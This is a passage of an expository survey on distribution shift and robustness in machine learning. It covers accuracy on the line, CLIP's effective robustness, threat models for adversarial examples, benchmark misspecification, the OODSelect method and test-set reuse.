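With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 90% in-distribution accuracy has about 81.5% out-of-distribution accuracy, and one with 95% has about 87.5%.

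Step 2 assumes that the shift doesn't depend on the classifier. Miller and colleagues point out that an adversary who knows the classifier can choose Δ to hurt it, and the line then disappears. The line can also fail if a model was pretrained on other data that contains information about Δ.

If the line holds for the shifts that matter to a developer, the model with the best ID accuracy is also the best choice for shifted data. Miller and colleagues infer that improving ordinary accuracy already improves robustness, meaning accuracy on shifted data. A new robustness method should then have to raise a model above the line, since better ordinary training can already move it along the line.

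They state this inference conditionally. Their formal conjecture covers named pairs of datasets and models trained by ERM on the training distribution alone, and they say researchers should not work only on ID accuracy. They found no precise linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy on the tissue patches of Camelyon17-WILDS. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that noisy data and nuisance features can even make the correlation negative.

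### Models trained on different data

The findings of 2020 and 2021 mostly concern image classifiers trained on the benchmark's own training set, with or without extra data. CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, learns from images and their captions and can classify ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet. Its effective robustness, measured against the line for ImageNet models, was far higher than that of earlier models.

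Later experiments traced this mainly to the training data. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) ruled out training set size as the cause, because changing the size while keeping the distribution fixed did not change effective robustness. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that CLIP models trained on a captioned version of ImageNet lacked effective robustness, whereas those trained on several other large image-text datasets had it. Learning from captions is therefore not enough to produce effective robustness.

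Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) argue in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that the measure had become misleading. They compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test set. The YFCC models appeared more robust when ImageNet was the ID test set, but the ImageNet models appeared more robust when held-out YFCC images were used instead. A model tends to do worse on an ID test set that doesn't match its training data, so the line predicts a low OOD accuracy for it, and its actual OOD accuracy looks high by comparison.

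Their remedy is to use one ID test set for each training distribution. If x and y are a model's accuracies on the two test sets, the expected OOD accuracy β(x, y) satisfies

log-odds of β(x, y) = u × (log-odds of x) + v × (log-odds of y) + c,

where u, v and c come from a fit across many models, including some trained on mixtures of the two datasets. The line becomes a plane, and effective robustness is the height above it.

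Models trained on LAION, another collection of images and text, had an average effective robustness of 5.96 percentage points over four shifted test sets by the old measure and −0.00 by the new one. For the YFCC models, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.77 points. The plane also predicted accuracy much better than the line. For the ImageNet and LAION models on ImageNet-R, R² rose from 0.216 with the line to 0.982 with the plane.

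CLIP's accuracy on shifted images is as high as before, but a model's accuracy on data like its own training data now explains nearly all of the apparent extra robustness. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) supports this explanation with CLIP models trained on different subsets of LAION. On ImageNet-R and a test set of sketches, a model trained on the "LAION-Natural" subset was much closer in effective robustness to an ImageNet model than one trained on "LAION-Rendition" was. The choice of subset made little difference on test sets of natural images.

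The new measure also has limits. Shi and colleagues found that a method that averages the weights of a CLIP model before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet kept 4.68 of its 8.29 points, but they draw no firm conclusion because such a model's training distribution is unclear. They also assume that the ID test sets resemble each other more than they resemble the shifted ones. Finally, the measure requires full knowledge of every model's training data, so outsiders can't directly apply it when a developer keeps that data private.

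## The case for stating a threat model before testing

A developer who reports 85% accuracy at a new hospital has established a fact about that hospital's images. If the model then fails at a third hospital, the 85% is still correct, and the developer can reply that the third hospital involved a different kind of shift. That reply isn't open to a developer who has named an uncertainty set U in advance and claimed that

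R(f; Q) ≤ τ for every Q in U,

where τ is the highest acceptable risk. A single distribution in U with a risk above τ refutes the claim, no matter who finds it or how long after publication.

Suppose the developers of the pneumonia model claim an error rate of at most 10% for any X-ray exposure within 20% of hospital A's setting. A year later, a hospital whose exposure is 15% higher measures an error rate of 25% on several thousand patients who otherwise resemble A's. This shows that the claim was false, without any argument over what the developers meant by "robust". Results from other hospitals can't refute a score on a fixed test set in this way, because the score implies nothing definite about other exposures. Benchmark makers can make scores apply beyond the tested hospitals by sampling hospitals at random from a stated population, but the resulting claim is about the average hospital,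 so one bad hospital doesn't contradict it.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) counts 18 proposed defences against adversarial examples that later researchers found less robust than first reported. The later researchers could show this because both sides accepted roughly the same limit on how far an attacker could change an image. Disputes were less productive where the rules were vague. For example, several papers on detecting attacks left unclear whether the attacker could respond to the detector, and Gilmer and colleagues think clearer rules might have avoided that round of claims and rebuttals.

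### The parts of a threat model

The practice comes from computer security. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, describes a threat model as an account of the attacker's goals and capabilities. Researchers who worked on spam filters, malware detectors and network intrusion had long studied attackers in this way, but much of the later research on adversarial examples developed without close links to their work. Gilmer and colleagues build on these older taxonomies and ask four questions about any attack on a classifier:

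- What does the attacker want? Any wrong label may be enough, or the attacker may need a particular one, such as the name of an employee with access to a building.
- What does the attacker know? They may have the whole model and its training data, or they may only be able to submit inputs and see the answers, perhaps a limited number of times.
- What may the attacker do? At one extreme, they receive a random image and may change it only in ways that no human could detect. At the other, they may submit anything. Between these, someone who streams a boxing match illegally must keep it watchable, and a spammer must get an advertisement across but can write the email from scratch.
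- Who moves first, and does the game repeat? A defender who sees the attack first can train on examples of it. A defender who must release a fixed model first has to withstand attacks designed for that model.

The threat model affects what an error rate means. In an example that Goodfellow discusses, an intruder wears patterned glasses to fool a face recognition system at a guarded entrance. If the intruder can only test the glasses at the entrance, each failure risks arrest, so a low error rate is a deterrent. If the intruder can buy a copy of the system, they can test glasses at home until a pair works.

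### A ranking under a stated limit

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, set up a public ranking of defences with an explicit threat model. The attacker knows everything about the model, starts from an ordinary test image x with label y, and may add any change δ from a stated set Δ. In one version, for the small images of CIFAR-10, Δ contains every δ that changes no pixel value by more than 8/255 of its range. The limit is small enough that the true label should stay the same. The measure is

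robust accuracy = share of test images for which f(x + δ) = y for every δ in Δ.

Nobody can calculate robust accuracy exactly for large networks, so Croce and colleagues search for a harmful perturbation δ for each image. Each success lowers the score, but a failed search doesn't prove that none exists, so the reported figure is an upper limit on the true one. They run four search methods in turn, each on the images that the previous methods failed to break, and they test submitted models themselves instead of relying on the developers' figures. If anyone finds a stronger attack, the ranking also records the lower result. In a 2021 version, the top CIFAR-10 model labelled 92.23% of unaltered images correctly. Its robust accuracy was 66.58% under the standard attacks and 66.56% under the strongest attack known.

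A fixed collection of attacks would have the same weakness as a fixed test set. A defence can make one kind of search fail without removing the model's errors, and a different search will find them. Evaluators therefore have to study how each defence works and design a test for it. Croce and colleagues exclude from their ranking three types of model that tend to obstruct the standard searches, flag results that look unreliable, and invite outsiders to submit tailored attacks. The exclusions make the ranking more trustworthy but less complete.

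An evaluation is easy to identify as faulty when a model appears to do better against a more powerful attacker, a problem Gilmer and colleagues warn about. A more powerful attacker can always copy a weaker one, so such a result means that the search for attacks was incomplete.

### Precise rules without a real attack

Gilmer and colleagues mainly object that the small-perturbation game, although precise, matches few real security concerns. They looked for a product or service that someone would want to attack and where the change had to be undetectable, but found no compelling case. The usual example in the papers they surveyed was a stop sign subtly altered to make a self-driving car misread it. An attacker who wanted to cause a crash could cover the sign with a bag or knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Self-driving cars must cope with blown-down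 signs anyway. Similarly, someone streaming a pirated boxing match can crop the video noticeably to evade copyright detection, because viewers will put up with it.

The limit on pixel changes is also a poor measure of what people notice. Moving a whole image sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but for most images it counts as a large change because it alters so many pixel values. Raising the limit enough to allow this shift would also allow changes that anyone would see.

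Many of the defences also increased the error rate on ordinary images. This makes the defended models more vulnerable to what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes the model will get an ordinary image wrong. Anyone who claims such a defence improves security needs to explain why small perturbations are a bigger danger than mistakes on ordinary images.

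An experiment with handwritten digits by Gilmer and colleagues shows that a correct robustness claim may be of little use. The best defence at the time was designed to withstand changes of up to 0.3 to each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and had survived many attempts to break it within that limit. When Gilmer and colleagues let the attacker alter the background pixels freely while leaving the digit legible, the defended model's accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack, which drew a line across the image at a random angle, needed a median of only six attempts to cause an error. Neither result refutes the original claim, because both attacks go beyond the stated limit, but a company that needed to recognise legible digits would have gained little from it.

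A threat model's limits therefore need to be both precise and justified. Gilmer and colleagues recommend starting from a real system and, ideally, from attacks that people already use. They praise earlier work on a spam filter designed for senders who deliberately misspelled telltale words. When the permitted changes are hard to define mathematically, they suggest listing families of changes that preserve an image's content, holding some out of training, and testing on the ones held out. They describe their own attack scenarios as sketches, and their criticism applies only to research that claims to improve security.

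### Small perturbations as basic research

Goodfellow, a co-author of the 2018 paper, partly dissents in its notes. He argues that work on small perturbations is useful basic research if it reveals how deep networks succeed or fail, and that it may later help with realistic threats. *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models*, a 2019 post, discusses the same distinction and adds that people in media and policy often miss it.

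Croce and colleagues take a similar position and call robustness to small perturbations "necessary but not sufficient". It is necessary if the realistic changes include the small ones, because any failure on a small change is then also a failure on a realistic one. They also list uses for this robustness outside security, such as making models easier to interpret or to adapt to new tasks.

The defence is reasonable, but it depends on progress in the simple game carrying over to other problems. Gilmer and colleagues report that the game began as a toy problem in the hope that this would happen, but that the best solutions so far seemed not to generalise to other threat models. The comparison by Taori and colleagues two years later also suggests that progress carries over poorly, since robustness to adversarial attacks predicted little about performance on new photographs.

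Goodfellow also disagrees about the remedy. In the 2018 paper, he argues that developers should weight ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack by how often they expect an attacker to be present. In one comparison reproduced in the paper, a defence was worth using only if attackers would be present at least 7.1% of the time.

In 2019 Goodfellow added that lower error rates alone can't protect a fixed model from an attacker who repeats a successful input. If the model's error rate is r, the attacker needs 1/r attempts on average to find a mistake. Over m attempts, the error rate becomes about

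(m − 1/r)/m.

With an ordinary error rate of r = 2% and m = 10,000 attempts, the attacker finds a mistake after about 50 attempts and repeats it for the rest, so the model is wrong about 99.5% of the time. To be wrong only 5% of the time under this attack, the model would need an ordinary error rate of about 0.01%. The usual robustness score doesn't capture this problem because it is calculated as if each attack started from a new random image. A threat model should therefore state which test cases may occur and whether they are independent.

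### A threat model for one hospital

Most shifts between hospitals involve no attacker, but similar questions apply. An uncertainty set or a parametric robustness set specifies only what may change. A full threat model also specifies who or what chooses the change, what each side can observe, and what counts as failure. The table gives one for the pneumonia model. Its bounds are illustrative, and a real hospital would set them with its doctors and radiographers.

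| Part of the threat model | Statement |
|---|---|
| Age may change | Over-80s make up 10% to 40% of patients with pneumonia, and 10% to 40% of those without it (20% of each at hospital A) |
| The illness rate may change | 5% to 30% of X-rayed patients have pneumonia |
| The scanner may change | Exposure is within 20% of hospital A's setting |
| What stays fixed | Adults only; frontal chest images; the same diagnostic criteria; the same distribution of images for each combination of age group, diagnosis and exposure |
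| Who or what chooses | Local illness, referral patterns and purchasing decisions; nobody is trying to cause errors, but all three changes may occur together |
| What each side observes | The developers have hospital A's labelled records and these ranges. The new hospital sees ages and exposure at once, and confirmed diagnoses after 30 days. Nobody retrains the model in the meantime |
| What counts as failure | Under any permitted combination, the model misses more than 10% of patients with pneumonia or flags more than 20% of those without it |

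The limit on false alarms is necessary because a model that flagged every patient would never miss a case. The illness rate affects neither measure, since each is a rate within one diagnosis and the table fixes what those patients' images look like. At a given exposure, the miss rate is

a × (miss rate for over-80s) + (1 − a) × (miss rate for everyone else),

where a is the share of over-80s among patients with pneumonia. This is a straight line in a, so the worst case is always at 10% or 40%, and the developers need to check only those two values at each exposure.

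Suppose the model misses 12% of cases among the over-80s and 5% among everyone else at hospital A's exposure, and 20% and 7% at the lowest permitted exposure. The overall miss rate is 6.4% at hospital A. It rises to 7.8% if only the age mix changes and to 9.6% if only the exposure changes. If both change, it is 12.2% and the model fails, although a developer who tested the two changes separately would have approved it.

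A new hospital can test the claim too. If its patients and scanner are within the ranges and the model misses 60 of its first 400 pneumonia cases, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is roughly 12% to 19%, entirely above the limit, so the claim is very probably false. The same result at a children's hospital would not count against the claim, because the threat model excludes children. Stating the ranges does not show whether real hospitals stay within them.

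When there is no attacker, the developers also have to justify using the worst case, because a natural shift such as an influenza season isn't chosen to exploit a model's weaknesses. For this reason, when Croce and colleagues rank models on blur, noise and similar corruptions, they average the results instead of taking the worst. An average suits conditions that vary from one patient to the next, but it is less suitable when a condition persists. A hospital may keep the same scanner for years, and its patients gain nothing from the model's better results elsewhere.

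### Benchmarks built from listed changes

As a middle course, some benchmark makers list each permitted change, as in a threat model, and then generate a shared set of test cases from the list. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) does this for robot policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. It starts from 40 simulated tasks, such as putting a chocolate pudding in a basket, and defines 42 types of change. Of these, 22 are in place before the robot starts, such as a new object colour, and 20 occur while it is working, such as a camera cutting out.

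Each type of change has a constraint. For example, an added obstacle must leave a collision-free route, and a reworded instruction must keep the same goal. The researchers reviewed videos of every case in six rounds and removed the invalid ones, which left 1,648 combinations of a task and a change. The catalogue isn't quite a complete threat model, because the researchers set the size of each change separately for each task, and the catalogue's general definitions mostly give no numerical range.

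The researchers tested 17 policies on eight of the tasks. Success rates ranged from 63.8% to 98.5% without changes. They averaged 33.9% to 71.2% under the changes made before the task and 35.3% to 81.8% under those made during it. Worst-case success rates would be much lower than these averages. For example, MolmoAct2, which had the best average under changes made before the task, never succeeded when the change affected the timing of the robot's control.

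The low scores on combined changes are hard to interpret. The policy π0.5 succeeded 70.0% of the time when the fit between object and container changed, and 92.5% of the time when the object's colour changed. If the two changes caused failures independently, it should have succeeded about 65% of the time under both, but it succeeded only 12.5% of the time. Four other policies scored between 9.2% and 12.9%. A policy that always completed one of the eight tasks and never the others would score 12.5%. Because different policies scored so similarly, the combination may have made most of the tasks impossible. The six rounds of review covered only cases with a single change.

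*LIBERO-Pro2.0* also reports that robustness can be learned. After extra training on ten of the changes, π0.5's average success under those changes rose from 47.9% to 70.1% on tasks not used in that training. Success rose from 19.8% to 96.3% with obstacles in the path, but only from 8.1% to 20.8% with altered cameras. The types of change were the same in training and testing, so the experiment doesn't show how the policy would handle a new type. Gilmer and colleagues' proposal to hold out whole families of changes would measure that.

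Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, test models that predict where road users will move next. They mostly create shifts by dividing existing data differently, without altering it. A characterisation function c describes each recorded traffic scene, for instance by scoring its risk. A splitting function then reserves part of the resulting distribution for testing, such as the riskiest 15%. Replacing c gives a different kind of shift, and changing the splitting function alters which scenes count as unseen. Navarro and colleagues applied three versions of this method to about 45,000 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and trained five models on each. The table shows the average change from validation scenes, which resemble the training data, to test scenes.

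| Scenes reserved for testing | Error in final position | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | +0.6% | −0.2% |
| Most irrelevant road users, with those users removed | +21.1% | −21.9% |
| Highest risk score | +10.9% | +25.6% |
| Unusual road layouts | +13.0% | −5.4% |

The choice of failure measure changes which shift looks most dangerous. Of the three shifts, the riskiest scenes caused the smallest increase in position error, which is the distance between the true final position and the nearest of six predictions. But they caused the only increase in collisions, which are counted when a predicted path comes within 0.25 metres of another road user's actual path.

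Navarro and colleagues gave each model two scores. The quality score compared the model with a simple one that ignores the map and other road users, and the stability score compared it with the same model trained and tested on a random split. The two scores ranked the models in nearly opposite order. The simple model was the most stable, partly because its accuracy was already low.

Knowing the rule for the split doesn't show whether a model did worse because the test scenes were unfamiliar or because they were harder. Koh and colleagues avoided this problem by testing two models on the same photographs of wheat. The stability score doesn't distinguish the two causes either, because the random split has different test scenes. Re-splitting also limits the shifts to conditions in the original dataset, so a road layout that Waymo never recorded can't appear in the test.

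## Do benchmarks contain the shifts they claim to test?

Researchers often use shared test sets to compare methods for avoiding spurious correlations, with mostly discouraging results. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, ran nine algorithms on DomainBed, their suite of seven datasets, and found that carefully implemented ordinary training (ERM) matched the state of the art across all of them. The specialised methods may not work, or the datasets may never penalise a model for using a spurious correlation, in which case removing one would not improve the model's score.

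Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the problem lies in the datasets. They call a benchmark for spurious correlations misspecified if it lacks shifts that harm models relying on those correlations.

### When a shift penalises a shortcut

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article about this work, gives a medical example. In one dataset, X-rays of collapsed lungs often showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model can learn to look for the tube, and will then miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. But if the test images come from a second hospital where most patients with collapsed lungs also have tubes, the tube is still a good clue, and a model that uses it may beat one that examines only the lungs.

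Let f_all be the best model for P that uses every clue, and f_stable the best one that uses only clues whose link to the label is the same in P and Q, such as the appearance of the lung. In the notation used so far, the benchmark can expose reliance on the spurious clue if

R(f_all; P) < R(f_stable; P) and R(f_all; Q) > R(f_stable; Q).

A shift can reveal that a model relies on a clue only if the clue helps on the training distribution and hurts on the target distribution. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal this reliance. When they hold, accuracy on the line (the near-linear relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy across models) disappears.

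A simplified example, which is not from that paper, shows how large the shift has to be. Let Y be +1 for ill patients and −1 for healthy ones, in equal numbers. The stable clue is C = Y + noise and the spurious clue is S = aY + noise, where both noises are independent and standard normal. In training a = 1. A model that predicts illness when C + tS > 0 has an accuracy of

Φ((1 + ta)/√(1 + t²)),

where t is its reliance on the spurious clue. The best model for P has t = 1. The table compares it with a model that ignores S.

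| Strength of the spurious clue in Q (a) | Accuracy without the clue (t = 0) | Accuracy with the clue (t = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 84.1% | 92.1% |
| 0.8 | 84.1% | 89.8% |
| 0.41 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0 | 84.1% | 76.0% |
| −1 (reversed) | 84.1% | 50.0% |

At a = 0.8 the correlation has shifted, and the t = 1 model loses 2.3 percentage points as a result. A method that removed the spurious clue would lose another 5.7 points, even though this looks like a working robustness test. Removing the clue improves performance only after the clue has lost about 59% of its strength.

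Among models with t between 0 and 1, ID accuracy always rises with t. When a = 0.8, OOD accuracy also rises over most of that range, so the model with higher ID accuracy usually has higher OOD accuracy too. When a is between 0 and 0.8, OOD accuracy rises until t = a and then falls. When a is 0 or below, OOD accuracy falls over the whole range.

### What the audit found

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited datasets from DomainBed and WILDS. Most still showed accuracy on the line, which suggests that these datasets are misspecified for this purpose. The researchers catalogued a few well-specified datasets and advised benchmark makers to look for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change the correlations. They also found that spurious correlations were a concern in Civil Comments, a collection of online comments.

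The coloured digits that Arjovsky and colleagues used to test IRM clearly meet the requirement, because a model trained in the ordinary way did far worse on the reversed colours than one using only shape could have. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) describes spurious signals as shifting strongly in these digits, in CelebA (a set of celebrity photographs) and in Waterbirds (where the usual background for each type of bird changes). It describes the typical DomainBed shift as subtler.

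Even a benchmark with a harmful shift may show only small gains from removing the spurious clue. In that paper's version of the coloured digits, with 500 training images, ordinary training scored 69.0% on the shifted data, IRM 72.0%, and a comparison model without access to colour 82.0%. With 2,000 images, the scores were 90.0%, 91.0% and 93.0%. IRM's lead over ordinary training with 500 images is only slightly larger than the variation between training runs.

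The training domains matter as much as the test set. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) also used coloured digits, and standard methods did badly on a test domain where the colour correlation was strongly reversed. Adding another training domain with the usual correlation didn't help, but adding one with a reversed correlation brought the worst-case accuracy much closer to the median. A test set that exposes a shortcut with one choice of training data may therefore not expose it with another.

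Whether a benchmark is misspecified also depends on its purpose. If the second hospital wants to know how accurate a model will be on its own patients, the model's score on a representative sample of their X-rays is a good estimate, whether or not the model relies on detecting tubes. But that score is poor evidence that the model would work on untreated patients.

### Inverse correlations

Accuracy on the line is good evidence of misspecification only if the models being compared differ in how much they rely on the spurious clue. In the example with two clues, suppose that a = 0, so the shift is harmful, and that every model has t = 1 and the models differ only in how much noise they remove from both clues. One model has 92.1% ID accuracy and 76.0% OOD accuracy. Another, with 30% less noise, has 97.8% and 84.4%. After the probit transform, all such models lie exactly on a rising line, although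 each would do better on the target without the spurious clue.

Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that this problem had affected earlier studies. They took ten networks trained on the tissue patches of Camelyon17-WILDS and retrained only the last layer of each, with ten random seeds and for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. Within nearly every network, longer retraining raised ID accuracy and lowered accuracy at the new hospital. The pattern was clearer in a second set of 24,000 models trained to rely on different features.

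They then plotted only the ordinary models with ten passes, combining all ten networks. The inverse pattern disappeared, and the models had similar ID accuracy but very different OOD accuracy. An earlier study by other researchers had reported the same result and concluded that there was no trade-off. Many studies also discard any model whose ID accuracy is below the best, which removes the models that could reveal a trade-off.

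Teney and colleagues found inverse correlations between ID and OOD accuracy on four of five further datasets. These included Waterbirds and a dataset on which models sort abstracts of research papers from a different period than the training data into 172 categories. The team says it is difficult to estimate how common such cases are. The trade-off isn't inevitable, since methods that add knowledge about the task have beaten the team's best models on the tissue patches in both ID and OOD accuracy.

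Teney and colleagues call an inverse correlation "misspecification", because ordinary training then optimises the wrong thing. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues instead call a benchmark "misspecified" when ordinary training does well on it. A dataset with a strong inverse correlation could therefore be misspecified in the first sense and well specified in the second.

A benchmark can be badly specified even if in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy don't fall on a line. Teney and colleagues show a case where models trained on infographics are tested on quick drawings and none does well, so the test can't separate good methods from bad ones. Sanyal and colleagues traced negative correlations between the two accuracies to noisy data and nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task. Larger datasets didn't remove these correlations and could even make them worse. A plausible explanation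 is that models fit mislabelled training examples by using irrelevant details, which then cause errors on other data. If so, cleaning the labels might help more than removing a particular shortcut.

Stanford HAI reports advice to prioritise benchmarks that don't show accuracy on the line. This is a reasonable first filter, but benchmark makers still have to find out why the pattern is absent.

### How an average can hide a failure

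A test set can also contain a harmful shift that its average score hides. Suppose ID accuracy rises from 80% with model A to 90% with model B. For half of the patients in the OOD test set, accuracy rises from 70% to 90%, but for the other half it falls from 40% to 30%. Average OOD accuracy still rises from 55% to 60%, so the results appear to fit accuracy on the line, even though half of the patients would be better off with model A.

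If the second group makes up a share w of the test set, switching to model B changes the average by

20(1 − w) − 10w = 20 − 30w percentage points.

The average therefore improves until the group that B harms exceeds two thirds of the data.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched existing benchmarks for such groups. Their method, called OODSelect, works as follows:

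1. Train many models on the same ID data, and measure each one's ID accuracy on held-out examples.
2. For each model i and each OOD example j, record zᵢⱼ = 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Fix a number S, and search for the S examples that give the lowest correlation, across models, between ID accuracy and accuracy on those examples. Both accuracies go through the probit transform first.
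4. Calculate the correlation again on models that played no part in the search.

There are far too many subsets to try them all. Step 3 therefore gives each example a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1 and uses gradient descent to minimise

correlation + λ(S − Σ sⱼ)²,

where the second term keeps the total weight close to S. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues used 60% of the models for the search, 20% to choose between its results, and 20% for the final figures. They count a correlation of −0.3 or lower as inverse. The table gives the largest subset that met this standard in each dataset. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models can't dominate it.

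| OOD data | Models | Correlation on all data | Largest inverse subset | Correlation on subset | Rank correlation on subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1,800 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments | 710 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue patches, hospital 5 | 944 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Photographs (VLCS) | 4,200 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
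| Tissue patches, hospital 4 | 944 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wildlife photographs | 2,980 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches (PACS) | 2,804 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The chest X-ray models were trained on four collections to detect whether an image showed any abnormality, and tested on images from a fifth. A plot in the paper shows slightly different correlations for this dataset, 0.86 on all the images and −0.60 on the selected 55,000. The negative correlation was much stronger on 40,000 images, at −0.97.

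PACS is at the other extreme. Its models were trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons, then tested on sketches. Only about 6% of the sketches qualified, and on those the correlation had a standard error of 0.17 and the rank correlation was positive, which is very weak evidence of a hidden failure. The rank correlation was also positive on the selected patches from hospital 5, so the claim that outliers don't affect the conclusions holds for the X-rays but not for every dataset.

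Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues attribute accuracy on the line to the absence of harmful shifts. But OODSelect suggests that some of the same benchmarks do contain harmful shifts, and that gains on the remaining examples outweigh the losses.

The size of a subset can be misleading, however. Suppose a subset has 1,000 images, and every model gets the same 900 right. On the other 100, accuracy falls from 70% to 50% as ID accuracy rises. The correlation is about as strong for the whole subset as for those 100 images, but accuracy on the whole subset falls only from 97% to 95%. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The correlations show that models with higher ID accuracy tend to score lower on a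 subset, but not that the best model is the worst one there or that it fails on most of the images.

### Does the search create its own result?

An obvious objection is that OODSelect picks examples to produce a negative correlation, so finding one proves little. An example with two models shows how easy this can be. Suppose A is right on 800 of 1,000 images, B is right on 900, and their errors are independent. About 80 images are right only for A, and 180 only for B. If we remove 101 of those 180, A gets one more image right than B on the remaining 899. The worse model then scores higher on a subset containing almost 90% of the data, without any spurious correlation.

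Using separate models for the final figures answers this version of the objection well. If errors were independent, images chosen to suit A would not suit other weak models, and the usual positive correlation would return when new models were tested. On the X-rays, the correlation stayed negative, though it was weaker when the models used for the search and those used for the final test came from different architecture families.

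But separate models don't rule out wrong labels in the test data, which would produce an inverse correlation with new models too. With two classes, a model that correctly diagnoses 90% of a group of mislabelled patients scores 10% on them, while one that correctly diagnoses 80% scores 20%.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues address this with two controls. Random subsets kept a strongly positive correlation, 0.84 for 55,000 X-rays. Small subsets of the most misclassified examples, which one would expect to contain many labelling errors, mostly had correlations near zero, though some were clearly negative, including −0.44 for 7,500 X-rays and −0.51 for 500 patches from hospital 5. OODSelect reached −0.98 and −0.87 at the same sizes, so the most misclassified examples don't reproduce the full effect, but labelling errors or general difficulty may account for some of it.

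Images with no abnormal finding made up 39% of the 55,000 images the search selected and 38% of the full set, so the search didn't simply pick out one class of X-ray. This makes it less likely that the better models merely traded missed cases for false alarms.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also selected the images farthest from the training data, as measured by CLIP's features. These subsets often had positive correlations, and the method consistently missed the weak and negative ones that OODSelect found. This matters for definitions of shift by distance, because an unusual image may not mislead a model, and an ordinary-looking one may lack the clue the model depends on.

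The main gap in the evidence is that Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues held out models but not images. They used the same X-rays for the search and the final figures, so the experiment doesn't show that a similar group exists among the hospital's next 70,000 patients. Finding that out requires a rule for recognising the group. The selected X-rays differ somewhat from the rest. For example, 68% of them carry the label "Pleural Other", a category for conditions of the lining around the lungs, compared with 61% of the full set. The difference is statistically significant but too small to identify the group. The researchers also tried to describe the selected natural images with language models, but got inconsistent results. They point out that models can use features that people can't see.

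The correlations on the selected subsets also depend on the kind of model. They were positive, from 0.62 to 1.00, for vision-language models, which classified the images without training on the benchmark's ID data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues don't treat this as robustness, because these models' training data may have included both the ID and the OOD images, or neither.

One could also argue that a correlation which improves accuracy across a whole hospital isn't spurious there. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues reply that it still harms the patients for whom it fails. The disagreement is partly about which target distributions to consider. If Q is the hospital's full population, the model that uses the correlation may be the right choice. If the uncertainty set also includes subpopulations, it may not be, but then someone must specify which ones. Allowing every subpopulation of a given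 size would not help, for the reason Hu and colleagues gave about DRO.

Naming the group in advance would avoid both problems. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues report that chest X-ray models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions. A third hospital could collect new X-rays of such patients, rank the models by in-distribution accuracy before looking at their results on the new X-rays, and check whether the order reverses.

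## Does repeated work on one fixed test set produce real progress?

Ranking the models before looking at new X-rays also guards against a more general problem with reusing benchmarks. Researchers use the same benchmarks for years, and each team can see how earlier models scored before building its own. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) describes the criticism that researchers may overfit to benchmarks over time and build models that exploit quirks of the data.

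Repeated work on one fixed test set could raise scores without real progress in two ways. Models may fit the particular test examples, so that their scores overstate their accuracy on other examples from the same distribution. Or methods may fit the particular shift, so that their scores are accurate for the benchmark's target distribution, Q₁, but poorly predict accuracy on any other Q. Testing on new examples from Q₁ would reveal the first problem but not the second.

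### Choosing the best of many models

Suppose researchers evaluate k models on a test set of n examples, and fix all the models in advance. For one model, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the test error differs from the true risk by ε or more to 2 exp(−2nε²). The chance that this happens to at least one of the k models is at most k times as large. Setting 2k exp(−2nε²) equal to 0.05 gives

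ε = √( ln(2k/0.05) / (2n) ).

With 10,000 examples, ε is 1.4 percentage points for one model, 2.3 for 1,000 models and 3.0 for a million. A team that tests 1,000 fixed models and publishes the best model's score is therefore unlikely to overstate that model's accuracy by more than 2.3 points.

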